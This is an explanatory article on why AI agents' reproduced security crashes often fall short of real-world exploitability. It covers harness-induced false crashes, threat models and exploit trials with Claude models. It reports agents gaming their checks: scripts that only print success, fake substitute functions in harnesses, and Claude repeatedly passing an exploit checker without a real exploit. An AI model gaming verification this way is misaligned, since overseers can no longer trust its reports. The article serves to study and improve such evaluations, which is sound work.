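# The gap between exploits reproduced in a test environment and exploitability in the real world

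## What a reproduced exploit proves and what an attacker still needs

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a computer system's security rules, for example by reading another user's files or running commands on a company's server. Security researchers have long looked for such flaws by reading code and by feeding programs strange inputs until something crashes. In the mid-2020s they began to hand much of this work to AI agents. An agent is a large language model inside an agent scaffold, which is the set of tools, prompts and control loop that let the model read code, run programs and test its findings. Many agents now trigger a suspected flaw before they report it, so the report includes a crash or a working attack that anyone can repeat on a test machine. An attacker may still have much to do before using the same flaw against real users, and sometimes cannot use it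 against them at all.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and exploits

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave in a way its developers did not intend. Whether a bug is also a vulnerability depends on the program's security policy and possible adversaries, as well as its code. *Vulnerability*, a reference page from CERT/CC, a long-standing coordinator of vulnerability reports, defines the term as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Most of the definitions it quotes from NIST, the US standards agency, add a "threat source" that could exploit the weakness. Many projects decide both the policy and the adversary in a threat model, which states whom the project defends against and which inputs and callers it trusts. The attack surface is every part of the system that an untrusted party can send data to or call, such as a network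 port or a file parser.

Many of the flaws that agents report are memory errors. Programs in C and C++ can write past the end of a buffer, a stretch of memory of fixed size, and often nothing visible happens when they do. Testers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program and reports when it misuses memory. Fuzzing supplies the inputs, running the software on very many generated files or messages while the tester watches for crashes. Because a whole browser or operating system is slow and awkward to fuzz, testers write a test harness, a small program that feeds inputs straight into one part of the software. (Some developers also use "harness" for the scaffold around an AI model, which is a different thing.)

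A reproducer, or proof of concept, is an input or script that makes a reported fault happen again. An exploit is a reproducer that gives the attacker more than a crash, such as the ability to run code or read secret data. A mitigation is a defence that leaves the fault in place but makes it harder to exploit.

### Why agents run what they find

Engineers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tried asking models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read code and give an opinion. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the rate of false positives made these audits impractical to scale.

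Part of the trouble is that vulnerabilities are rare compared with the number of places in a program where one might be. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025), a talk on the agents of the security company XBOW, uses the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Testing 10,000 people would produce about 100 false alarms and one true case, so a person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Similarly, a model that judges each place in a program correctly 99% of the time would report far more false vulnerabilities than real ones.

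XBOW required evidence that ordinary, non-AI code could check. Testers plant a random string somewhere no outsider should be able to read, so an agent that returns the string must have gained access. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, had already listed "perfect verification" among their principles for such systems, with a program crash as the typical sign of success. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls this sort of checker a "task verifier" and says it also gives the agent feedback as it works, so the agent can keep correcting itself until the check passes.

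Sanitizer checks did much to weed out invented bugs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that tools like AddressSanitizer "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations", and cites as evidence 112 Firefox bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all of them true positives. Anthropic's account of that work with Mozilla also gives 112 reports, but counts 22 vulnerabilities among them, 14 of high severity, and says that some of the test cases had no bearing on security. The two accounts agree if "true positive" means a genuine bug, which is all that a sanitizer can establish.

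*Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an AI system that searches for vulnerabilities, distinguishes a "proof of vulnerability" from a "proof of exploitability". The first shows a program violating a security property in isolation, usually in a test harness, while the second shows an attacker gaining a capability against a deployed system, from end to end. The paper writes the check for the second as a function O_C(E, π), which equals 1 if the proof π demonstrates the capability C in the environment E, and 0 otherwise. A result of 1 holds for the environment that the testers built, and it applies to somebody's server only to the extent that the server resembles that environment.

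### From a crash to harm

Six conditions must hold before a crash on a test machine can harm someone, and each needs a different kind of test.

1. The fault lies in the software and not in the test. To check, rerun the reproducer against an untouched copy of the release, and let code that the agent cannot alter decide the result.
2. Supported use can reach the faulty code. To check, send the same input through the program's public interface, without the harness.
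3. An attacker controls the input. To check, trace the data back to its origin and repeat the attack with only the access that an outsider would have.
4. People deploy the affected configuration. To check, try a default installation of a current release, and count the systems in use that match it.
5. The mitigations fail. To check, run a complete exploit with every standard defence switched on.
6. The result is worth having. To check, ask for a specific gain, such as the contents of a protected file, and have a person weigh it against the cost of the attack.

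A bug reproduced in a test harness may be impossible to trigger in the real program. Suppose a decoding function copies a message into a 64-byte buffer without checking the message's length. A test harness calls it with a length of 100, the copy runs 36 bytes past the end of the buffer, and AddressSanitizer stops the program. The agent files a report with a reliable reproducer. But every caller in the real program rejects messages longer than 64 bytes before calling the function, so an attacker cannot cause the overflow. The function is still fragile, and a careful maintainer might add a length check to it.

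Suppose instead that one of the callers is a network module that reads the length from the header of an incoming packet and passes it on unchecked. Anyone who can send the machine a packet can then overwrite its memory. The function, harness, crash and sanitizer report are the same as before, because whether the bug is harmless or a serious vulnerability depends entirely on code that the test never ran.

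Both versions occur in practice. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, by a maintainer who writes as defnull, describes a report about an internal function that converted bytes to text without catching a possible error. The reproducer called the function directly, bypassing the safeguards that normally surround it, and the reporter never showed a way to trigger the error from outside. Carlini and colleagues describe an example of the dangerous version, a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system. Its file-sharing server copied data from a network packet into a buffer with 96 bytes of room left. The code checked the length first, but against a limit of 400, so a reviewer who noted only that a check existed would have wrongly judged the code safe.

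### How each condition fails

When a language model writes the test, the test can appear to succeed without exploiting the intended flaw. *PoC-Gym* (2026), a study of reproducers written by language models, found scripts that only printed the expected result and others that attacked a copy of the vulnerable code written into the script. One script treated the presence of a file as proof of success, although the program created that file in normal operation. Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that made a quoting mistake and read its own machine's password file instead of the target's. A real crash can also have the wrong cause. Glazunov and Brand found that many solved problems in a benchmark of memory flaws could be passed by triggering an assertion (a built-in sanity check) that failed on any unexpected character. After they removed it and reran the tests, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76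 to 0.55.

Shakevsky and colleagues guard against such shortcuts by using secret values. To test whether an attacker can read files, for instance, their checker writes a fresh random value to a protected file and accepts the proof only if it returns that value, so guessing or printing "success" will not work.

Program analysis can provide some evidence of reachability without running the code. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) extracts the entry points and call paths that lead to a suspect line, and gives them to the agent as a guide to building an input. Shakevsky and colleagues similarly keep a dangerous operation as a candidate only if some chain of calls connects it to a place where outside data enters. On a set of known vulnerabilities, removing the step that identifies those entry points raised the number of candidates from 32,705 to 47,280,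 and the system found no more of the real ones. A chain of calls is weak evidence by itself, though, and only an input that gets all the way from the entry point to the operation can confirm that it is reachable. The invented decoding function, for example, would pass this filter even in its harmless version, because the callers exist and the filter ignores the length check inside them.

Whether an attacker controls the input often depends more on the threat model than on the code. Another report that defnull received warned that attackers could run code on a server by forging signed cookies, if they had first stolen the signing key. The breach in that case is the theft, and the code execution follows from it. But a test that assumes a breach can still be fair. When Mozilla has agents look for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, it lets them modify the browser's source code, as long as the modified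 part runs only inside the sandboxed process. Under Mozilla's threat model, an attacker may already have taken over that process, which is why the sandbox exists.

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have written down where they draw this line. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, excludes anything done by the root user, who already has full control of the machine. It also excludes crashes caused by a maliciously crafted disk image, because mounting a disk requires administrator rights. Tarreau (2026), who submitted the text, explained that automated tools had increased the number of security reports, most of which described regular bugs. The accompanying guide attributes this to reporters being unaware of the threat model.

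The same list rules out outdated kernels, experimental drivers, debugging-only features, and faults that appear only in emulators or on machines with tens of thousands of processors. Carlini and colleagues note that two of the Linux exploits they showcase need a network-administration privilege that most hardened machines do not give to ordinary users. But guesses about what people deploy can also underestimate exposure. XBOW's agents found a file-reading flaw in a demo app that comes with MapProxy, a map server. Dolan-Gavitt reported that real hosts were exposing the demo to the internet, which no one could have learned from reading the source code.

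Three mitigations matter most for memory errors, though none of them removes the bug. A stack canary is a secret value that the compiler places between a function's buffers and the saved address where the program will continue afterwards. The program checks the value before it leaves the function and stops if an overflow has changed it. Address randomisation puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite a pointer does not know which address to put in it. A sandbox confines a risky process, such as the one that draws a web page, so that hostile code inside it cannot open the user's files or take over other programs.

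A system's other defences can be enough to stop an attacker who has found a flaw. The two Firefox exploits that Claude Opus 4.6 produced worked only in a test environment from which Anthropic had removed the sandbox. Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that allow writing outside a buffer, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. But Carlini and colleagues report that several thousand scans did not yield one working remote exploit. The model did much better when it started from an ordinary user's account on the same machine, combining two, three or four flaws to gain full control. Carlini and colleagues also expect defences that only make an attack tedious to become weaker, because a model at scale gets through tedious steps quickly.

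An exploit's importance also depends on what the attacker gains from it. The same model found an old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit and did not rate it critical. The kernel developers give the example of someone who builds a complete keyboard emulator to recover seven stray bytes of memory. Sometimes an exploit gives users nothing they don't already have. Dolan-Gavitt notes that many web interfaces for home storage devices intentionally let users read any file, so an agent can retrieve a planted string without finding a flaw. The severity of a crash depends on the software. Crashing a video player is a nuisance, but the crash that Claude Mythos Preview found in the OpenBSD operating system would let a stranger repeatedly take down any OpenBSD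 machine that answers ordinary network connections.

### What happens when the conditions multiply

Suppose that an agent reports 1,000 findings, and that 90% of them are real bugs. Suppose that supported use can reach 40% of the real ones, and that 20% of those remain exploitable with the mitigations on. These numbers are invented. They leave 900 real bugs, then 360 reachable ones, then 72 that an attacker could use:

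0.90 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.072, or 7.2%.

The agent's developer can truthfully advertise a true positive rate of 90%, but a reader who takes that for the share of dangerous findings overestimates it by a factor of more than twelve. Raising the true positive rate to 100% would lift that share only to 8%, because the other two rates keep it low, and a sanitizer measures neither of them. Multiplying the rates works only if each is a share of the findings that passed the previous step, which is one reason for caution about combining rates from different studies. Even the 90% may be too high for some harnesses, since the harness itself can cause the crash, and published experiments have measured how often this happens.

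Shakevsky and colleagues scanned 50 widely used open-source projects with a system that flagged 17,574 candidates. It produced a proof of vulnerability for 1,212 of them, about 7%, and also a proof of exploitability for 510, or 42% of those 1,212. The share that reached this last step varied widely between projects, from 49 of 56 findings in vLLM, a Python program for serving language models, to 3 of 180 in FreeBSD. A plausible reason is that many flaws in Python services let an attacker run commands directly, whereas a memory error in a kernel is only the start of an exploit. The 510 include denial-of-service attacks as well as break-ins, because the checkers accept both. The researchers had time to review and disclose only 100 findings, and at the time of writing had 12 CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

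### Errors in both directions

The 702 findings that dropped out between the two proofs may still be exploitable. Shakevsky and colleagues state that a rejected proof shows only that one attempt failed. The model may have lacked the skill, a safety filter may have stopped it, or the attack may have needed a second flaw. A working exploit, by contrast, proves that the flaw can be exploited on the machine it ran on.

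Tests can also hide bugs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a harness in which the model had added a bounds check before the call to the driver, which blocked the values the test needed to try. Another harness built an object with the wrong layout, so the analysis never reached the suspect line. The label on a crash can also be misleading. In 2024 a fuzzer found an error in the Linux kernel's network filtering and classified it as an out-of-bounds read, because the sanitizer flags the first bad access. As Carlini and colleagues explain, the code then wrote to the same wrong position, which is far more useful to an attacker than a read.

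Expert reviewers make the same mistake. Ivanti, which sells equipment for remote access to company networks, learned of a buffer overflow in its Connect Secure product that an attacker could trigger only with digits and full stops. The company "evaluated and determined" that nobody could run code that way, according to its statement in SecurityWeek, and fixed the flaw in February 2025 as an ordinary product bug, without a CVE. The security firm Mandiant then found a Chinese hacking group using it. DIVD (2025), a Dutch group of volunteers who warn the owners of vulnerable systems, records that attackers could run code through it without logging in. A flaw in F5's BIG-IP Access Policy Manager, which controls access to company networks, was also underrated at first. NCSC NZ's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) notes that the flaw was originally classed as denial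 of service, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and was reclassified as remote code execution, with a score of 9.8, in March 2026. By then, an attacker had already used it to run code, according to CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in F5 BIG-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026).

In the invented example, reviewers set aside 540 of the 900 real bugs as unreachable. If they were wrong about one in ten, attackers could reach 54 more bugs and, at the same 20% rate, use about 11 of them. That would raise the number of dangerous findings from 72 to 83, and nobody is hurrying to fix the additional 11. The calculation also treats each bug separately, although attackers combine flaws that are useless on their own.

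Mozilla would rather overrate a bug's severity than underrate it. Its engineers generally do not build exploits to find out whether a bug is dangerous, because they would rather spend the time finding and fixing more bugs. If AddressSanitizer reports one of the familiar kinds of memory error, and ordinary browsing can trigger it, Mozilla rates the bug as high severity and assumes that somebody could exploit it with enough effort. Mozilla acknowledges, however, that a single bug of this kind is usually not enough to compromise Firefox.

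## Experiments on crashes caused by the test harness

A library is code that other programs call, such as a video codec or an XML parser, so fuzzing one requires a harness to make the calls. People who knew the library used to write the harness. Language models now write harnesses by the hundred, and many of the resulting crashes come from mistakes in the harness rather than bugs in the library. Several research groups measured this problem in 2026. Their false-positive rates range from zero to more than 99%, partly because the groups counted different things.

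### How a harness makes sound code crash

Every function in a C library has a contract, the set of conditions its caller must meet. The caller may have to initialise an object before using it, or pass a buffer of a certain size. Documentation and source code comments describe part of the contract, but some conditions exist only in the habits of the library's maintainers. A model that writes a harness has to infer the whole contract.

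*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces one false crash in libaom, a library that Chromium and other software use for AV1 video. The harness used a random byte to select one of two picture formats, I420 or I444. Both store a picture as one plane of brightness values and two planes of colour values, but each colour plane has one value for every four pixels in I420 and one for every pixel in I444. The harness always allocated memory for I420. For a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, that means 10,000 bytes for brightness and 2,500 for each colour plane. Whenever the random byte selected I444, the encoder treated every plane as 10,000 bytes long and read past the end of the first colour buffer. This crash does not occur in programs that allocate their planes correctly.

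Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation*, had similar problems with HarnessAgent, their generator, which writes harnesses for any function in a project, including internal ones. Some harnesses skipped the setup that normally precedes an internal function, so they called it in a state that the library never enters. Others freed an object that the library still owned, so the same memory was freed twice, or gave a buffer length that did not match the buffer. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking More, Harnessing Better*, describe a subtler error in harnesses from their generator, SynapseFlow. C functions that handle text read until they reach a zero byte. Some harnesses passed them raw fuzzer output with no zero byte at the end, so the functions read on into other memory.

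A model that cannot find the right function may also invent one. When asked for a harness for the DNS server BIND 9, one model wrote its own routine to create a buffer instead of calling the project's initialiser. In other cases the model wrote a substitute for the function under test, so the harness compiled and ran without testing the real code. In tests where DeepSeek V3.2 had little information about the project and nothing checked for fakes, Yang and colleagues found such fake definitions in 24 of the 61 harnesses that passed validation. The *PoC-Gym* scripts that attacked their own copy of the vulnerable code used much the same shortcut.

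Experienced developers make these mistakes too. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to audit 586 harnesses that such developers had written for OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source projects. Many of the harnesses had run for years. The audit found 53 violations of good practice, 14 of which caused false crashes. Maintainers have confirmed 45 of the 53. A faulty harness can also hide a real bug. One for the encryption library OpenSSL called functions in the wrong order, and the corrected version exposed an out-of-bounds read that had been in the code for more than 25 years.

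### Why the sanitizer report looks the same

AddressSanitizer keeps a map of the memory a program may use and checks every read and write against it. The map marks freed memory and the zones around each buffer as forbidden. When the libaom encoder ran past the colour buffer, AddressSanitizer correctly reported a heap buffer overflow with a read of 475 bytes. But the map records only how large each buffer is, not how large it should be. AddressSanitizer would have printed the same kind of report if the harness had allocated the right amount of memory and the encoder had miscalculated the width of the picture.

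The call trace, which lists the functions that were running at the time of the crash, makes the cause even harder to identify. Here the bad read happened in an internal copying routine, and the trace shows six libaom functions between the read and the harness. A reader would suspect the copying routine first. PromeFuzz, an earlier tool that has a model judge each crash from the trace and from summaries of the library's functions, classified the crash as a library bug. Its summary of the encoding function was correct but left out the rule that the harness broke. That rule was in a separate file that defines the picture formats, and nothing in the trace pointed to that file.

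Where a program crashes is therefore weak evidence of whether the program or the harness is at fault. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) still relies on crash location when it scores models by the number of distinct crashes they can trigger. It rejects crashes in the harness's own code and runs that print nothing, and it awards points only if a crash looks the same in three runs. The false libaom crash would pass, because it happened inside libaom. The risk of counting harness errors as bugs is smaller here than in the generation studies, because the models cannot edit the harnesses, which come from published bug reports. Claude Opus 4.8 crashed 60 of the 77 targets. This result measures how well the model triggers crashes through a given harness, and the harness may have caused some of them.

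### What each study counted

Lyu and colleagues built FuzzAgent to write harnesses, run them and classify the crashes without human help. They tested it on 20 C and C++ libraries in five 24-hour runs. FuzzAgent recorded 1,098 crashes, merged duplicates, discarded those it attributed to the harness, and reported the remaining 128 as library bugs. After reviewing these by hand and considering maintainers' feedback, the researchers accepted 102 and rejected 26, a false-positive rate of 20.31%.

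Three earlier tools did far worse in the same experiment. PromptFuzz was wrong about 84 of its 89 candidates (94.38%), PromeFuzz about 315 of 316 (99.68%), and ProteusFuzz about 435 of 439 (99.09%). Three of FuzzAgent's developers had also built PromptFuzz, which somewhat eases the concern that researchers have an interest in seeing rival tools do badly.

FuzzAgent's advantage comes from how it examines a crash:

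1. It cuts the harness down to a short version that still crashes in the same way.
2. It reruns that version in a debugger and reads the values that the library was handling when it failed.
3. It searches the source code and documentation for rules about those values, including rules in files that the trace never mentions.
4. It marks each rule as satisfied, violated or unresolved, and gathers more evidence on the unresolved ones before deciding who is at fault.

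In the libaom case, the debugger shows an I444 picture with colour planes sized for I420, which makes the mistake easy to see. PromeFuzz has no debugging step, and Lyu and colleagues attribute 239 of its 315 errors to facts that exist only at run time. PromptFuzz instead runs each new harness briefly and discards it if it crashes. This catches crude misuse, but it misses mistakes that only unusual inputs trigger and discards any harness that quickly finds a real bug.

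Yang and colleagues had a model pick out functions that looked relevant to security in 11 libraries, generated working harnesses for 1,854 of them, and fuzzed each for an hour. They counted 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes, so about three in four were false. The proportion varied by library. Libtiff, which reads image files, had 11 false crashes for one real bug, while the braille library liblouis had one false crash for four real bugs. HarnessAgent calls internal functions directly, whereas FuzzAgent goes through a library's public functions, which probably explains part of the difference in their results.

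Sheng and colleagues designed their generator, QuartetFuzz, to prevent false crashes. It analyzes how a library's functions are meant to be called, writes the harness, and then tests the harness with inputs meant to expose misuse. They deployed 115 of its harnesses on 23 projects and got 81 crashes. QuartetFuzz's triage traced 37 to the library and 44 to the harness. More than half of the crashes were therefore false despite the design, but triage caught them before anyone reported them.

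SynapseFlow produced 40 distinct crashes across 25 projects, after automatic filtering had removed those in the harness code. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the 40 by hand and judged that 31 came from genuine bugs and 9 from misuse of the library.

*Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) reports no false crashes. Its harnesses for Java libraries triggered 14 crashes, all genuine, from three separate bugs. Java manages memory automatically and checks every array access, so a harness cannot free memory twice or pass a buffer shorter than its stated length. Most of the targets were also public methods that parse text, and a parser should handle any text it receives. The study cannot separate the effect of using Java from that of the methods targeted, and three bugs are a small sample.

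| Study | What it counted | Total | Judged genuine | Judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzAgent | Distinct crashes left after automatic triage | 128 | 102 | 26 (20.3%) |
| HarnessAgent | Crashes from one hour of fuzzing per harness | 58 | 15 | 43 (74.1%) |
| QuartetFuzz, crashes | Sanitizer crashes before triage | 81 | 37 | 44 (54.3%) |
| QuartetFuzz, reports | Reports sent to maintainers | 42 | 40, with 11 still unreviewed | 2 (4.8%) |
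| SynapseFlow | Distinct crashes left after automatic filtering | 40 | 31 | 9 (22.5%) |
| Java harnesses | All crashes, duplicates included | 14 | 14 | 0 |

The two rows for QuartetFuzz describe the same deployment. Its developers give a false-positive rate of 4.8%, which is two rejections out of 42 reports (37 from the main run and five from later runs with better starting inputs). In the raw crash output, the rate was 54%. FuzzAgent's 20% also covers only crashes that passed its triage, so it isn't comparable to QuartetFuzz's 54%. The 4.8% figure also counts 11 reports that were still awaiting review as accepted. Among the 31 that maintainers had answered, the rate is 6.5%. If they rejected all 11 pending reports, the rate for the full 42 would be 31%.

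The studies also use different definitions of a genuine bug. Of the 31 that Zhang and colleagues accepted, 7 were in deprecated functions, which the library keeps for old programs but no longer recommends. Another 17 were in functions marked as unsafe, whose callers must ensure that the arguments are valid. Only the remaining 7 went to maintainers as ordinary bug reports, and maintainers confirmed 5. A stricter reviewer might count a crash in an unsafe function as misuse, because the caller did not meet the function's requirements. Excluding those crashes would lower SynapseFlow's precision, the share of its crashes that are genuine, from 77.5% to at most 35%, or to 17.5% if crashes in deprecated functions were also excluded.

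A bug in a library can be hard to distinguish from a mistake in the test harness. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a function in the XML library Expat writes a fixed-size structure into memory supplied by the caller without checking that there is room. They count the overflow as a bug in Expat, but it happens only when the caller supplies too little memory, which is very close to the mistake that Lyu and colleagues blame on the harness in libaom.

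Published figures for PromeFuzz show how much such choices can matter. According to Sheng and colleagues, its developers reported a precision of 89.7%. Zhang and colleagues measured 42.9%, and Lyu and colleagues 0.32%. The three tests used different libraries and models, so no single cause explains the gap. But Zhang and colleagues counted 21 genuine bugs, 15 in unsafe functions and 6 in deprecated ones. If they had excluded both groups, their measured precision would have been zero.

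### Mistakes that the code cannot settle

FuzzAgent's 26 remaining errors fall into two groups, one much harder to fix than the other. The researchers caught 20 of the errors themselves by reproducing the crashes. In 12 of these, FuzzAgent had missed a rule in the library's documentation, and in the other 8 it had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. Better models should make fewer mistakes like these. When Lyu and colleagues gave the same 20 crashes to a different model, GLM-5.2, it correctly attributed 14 to the harness. But all 20 were already known to be false alarms, so the test doesn't measure how many real bugs GLM-5.2 would have dismissed.

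The harder group consists of six candidates that passed the researchers' own review and were identified only when maintainers replied. One was an ordinary harness mistake. In three, the maintainers regarded the behaviour as expected under unwritten rules. For instance, the video library libvpx ran out of memory on a file that declared an enormous picture. The format permits pictures of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels, and the maintainers accept that a valid file can need enough memory to hold one. In the last two cases, the maintainers agreed that the program failed but considered the repair out of scope for the current release.

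In those five cases, the code behaved just as FuzzAgent described, so more debugging would not have settled them. Settling them required knowing what the maintainers expect their library to withstand, and no file in the project contained that information. Lyu and colleagues suggest giving the agent a record of each project's decisions, such as the input sizes it accepts and the kinds of report it declines. Until then, they treat a manual check before disclosure as part of the process. Only six of the 108 candidates that survived internal review (5.6%) fell into this group, but the share could be higher in projects with more unwritten rules.

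### Crashes that real hardware rules out

Fuzzing firmware, the software built into devices such as thermostats and door locks, raises a similar problem even without a harness function. The chips in these devices are too slow for efficient fuzzing, so researchers usually run the firmware in an emulator on an ordinary computer. The fuzzer supplies the values the firmware would normally read from its sensors, radio or USB port. *FirmReBugger* (Duong, Chesser et al., 2026), a benchmark for comparing firmware fuzzers, defines a false positive as a crash that arises from an emulated state that real hardware cannot enter.

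They illustrate this with a USB port. The firmware sets the size of the USB controller's receiving buffer and reserves a buffer of the same size in main memory. When a packet arrives, the controller reports the number of bytes, and the firmware copies that many into main memory without checking the number. The check is unnecessary on the device because the controller can never report more bytes than its own buffer holds. In the emulator, however, the fuzzer supplies the number. If both buffers hold 64 bytes and the fuzzer supplies 500, the firmware writes far past the end of its buffer, which no USB packet could make it do on the device.

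Duong and colleagues keep these false positives in their benchmark and label them, arguing that reaching one still shows that a fuzzer got deep into the code. This is reasonable for comparing fuzzers. Someone counting flaws in actual devices would have to remove them, which requires knowing what the hardware guarantees as well as what the firmware does.

### Why the Firefox reports held up

Carlini and colleagues' claim that sanitizers separate real bugs perfectly from invented ones seems hard to reconcile with false-positive rates of 20% to 99%. But all 112 Firefox reports they cite were true positives, and luck is an unlikely explanation. If the reports were independent and each had a probability p of being false, the chance of no false reports would be (1 − p)^112, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 2.6%. Reports from a single campaign are not really independent, but FuzzAgent's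 20% is still far above that threshold.

The two results are compatible because the tests enter the software at different points. A browser is meant to open pages from strangers, whatever they contain. Firefox may reject a malformed page or display it badly, but it should never misuse memory. If a page makes an unmodified Firefox misuse memory, no caller can have broken the rules, so the sanitizer report is enough to establish a bug. The page also reaches Firefox the same way an attacker's page would.

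A library function relies on its caller to meet certain requirements, and in these tests the harness is the caller. A sanitizer can rule out an imagined memory error, because running the code triggers no error. It cannot detect that a harness has called the function in a way no real program would, because the resulting memory error is real. Carlini and colleagues' claim therefore holds for tests that feed data to a whole program through its normal inputs, but the harness studies show that it does not extend to arbitrary function calls.

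A harness that calls only public functions can still produce false crashes. In the false libaom crash, the harness called a public function, but the picture object it had built caused the crash. Attackers normally send bytes, and the application builds the objects and makes the calls. A harness therefore resembles the browser case much more closely when it passes bytes to a function designed to parse untrusted files than when it assembles the library's internal objects by hand.

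Sheng and colleagues turn part of this idea into a formal rule for QuartetFuzz. Let H be the harness, b an input, and A the line of library code where the crash occurs. The rule requires that

crash(H(b), A) ⇒ there exist H′ and b′ such that crash(H′(b′), A),

where H′ is a harness that calls only public functions and respects their contracts. Put simply, if a crash is reachable only by going around the library's defences, it does not count. The decoding function from the earlier example, whose callers all reject long messages, would fail this test if those callers were the only way in.

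QuartetFuzz can only approximate the rule. It looks for a chain of calls from a public function to the code of interest and, if it finds one, starts from that public function. Otherwise it starts from an internal function. Sheng and colleagues do not apply the rule to harnesses written by a library's own developers, who may have good reason to test an internal function directly and can judge the result.

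### Real library bugs that products may not expose

A crash that passes all these checks is a bug in the library, but an attacker may still be unable to reach it through any product that uses the library. Applications often call only a few of a library's functions, and many check data before passing it to them. None of the harness studies surveyed applications that use the libraries, so their counts of genuine bugs don't show how many an attacker could reach.

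Lyu and colleagues went furthest in testing whether crashes can occur without the harness. They examined the 21 bugs that FuzzAgent found in libaom and report that 7 can be triggered through the library's own command-line programs. The other 14 may or may not be reachable through other applications. Some of the 7 are triggered by crafted files and others by crafted command-line arguments. An attacker can send someone a file, but usually can't control the arguments that person uses to start a program. One of the bugs in the Java study is more clearly reachable by an attacker. About a kilobyte of malformed HTML crashes the jsoup parser, so any service that uses the affected version to parse pages from strangers and does not catch the error is exposed.

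Some of the libaom bugs, which have received four CVEs, are serious. One lets an attacker write to a chosen place in memory, and another reveals addresses, which defeats address randomisation. Lyu and colleagues describe how an attacker could combine the two to run code remotely. The attack requires an application that encodes AV1 video with SVC, an optional feature that produces video in several layers of quality. An application that only plays AV1 video never runs the encoder.

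## Exploit trials with defences removed and with defences in place

Even when an attacker can reach a memory error, the system's defences may limit the damage to a crash. Researchers use exploit trials to measure how far beyond a crash models can get. They give a model a known bug, ask for a working exploit, and have a program check the result. The score depends heavily on which defences the researchers leave on. In one trial of 898 bugs, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 with the standard defences off, but only 45 of those 157 with them on.

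### Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser

Firefox shows web pages in content processes, which are confined by the browser's sandbox. Each content process includes the JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages. Developers can also run the engine outside the browser, in a small program called a JavaScript shell.

In early 2026 Anthropic used a stripped-down shell to test whether Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the Firefox bugs it had found. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the shell as similar to a content process without a sandbox. To pass, an exploit had to read a secret file and write a copy of it to a set location. The shell gave JavaScript no permitted way to do either, so a genuine pass required breaking the engine's security. The checker ran each exploit in a freshly downloaded shell on a separate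 system, so changes Claude had made to its own copy could not affect the result. Claude still kept finding ways to pass without a real exploit, and the team had to harden the checker several times.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports about 350 attempts, with varied hints about which code to examine. The attempts cost about $4,000, and two succeeded. Five other Claude models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, never succeeded.

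One of the two exploits used CVE-2026-2796, a bug in Firefox's support for WebAssembly, a format that lets web pages run compiled code. An optimisation skipped the check that two pieces of code agree on the type of data passing between them, so Firefox could treat a number as an object's memory address. Ben Asher and colleagues think this bug may have been easier to exploit than the others, because the model did not have to arrange memory carefully or combine several flaws to get past other mitigations.

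Ben Asher and colleagues judged that Firefox's other layers of defence would have stopped both exploits. The exploits would still be of some use to an attacker who already had a way out of the sandbox.

A month later Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues report 181 working exploits, plus 29 runs in which the model gained control of the processor's registers, the small stores that hold the values the processor is working on. Controlling registers is only a step towards running code. The test conditions were no harder than before. According to a footnote in their post, the target imitated a Firefox content process but lacked the sandbox and the browser's other layers of defence.

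The post does not give the number of attempts that produced the 181 exploits. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the evaluation, gives the total as 250, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. Mythos Preview therefore wrote a full exploit in 72.4% of its runs, against 0.8% for Opus 4.6. This difference on the same task is strong evidence that the newer model is better at exploiting the engine. Neither model had to get past the sandbox, so the results provide no evidence about it.

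The 181 successful runs may also have exploited fewer than 181 different bugs. In the March trial, the model switched from another crash to CVE-2026-2796 and succeeded. If runs in the repeat could also switch, many of them may have exploited the same few easy bugs.

### Mostly low-tier crashes in OSS-Fuzz projects

Anthropic also scores its models on how serious a crash they can cause. It runs each model once at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz. It grades the worst crash from each run on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to a complete control-flow hijack (tier 5), in which the attacker decides which instructions the program executes next.

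Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100, but tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5, which is a full hijack. It hijacked about one entry point in 700.

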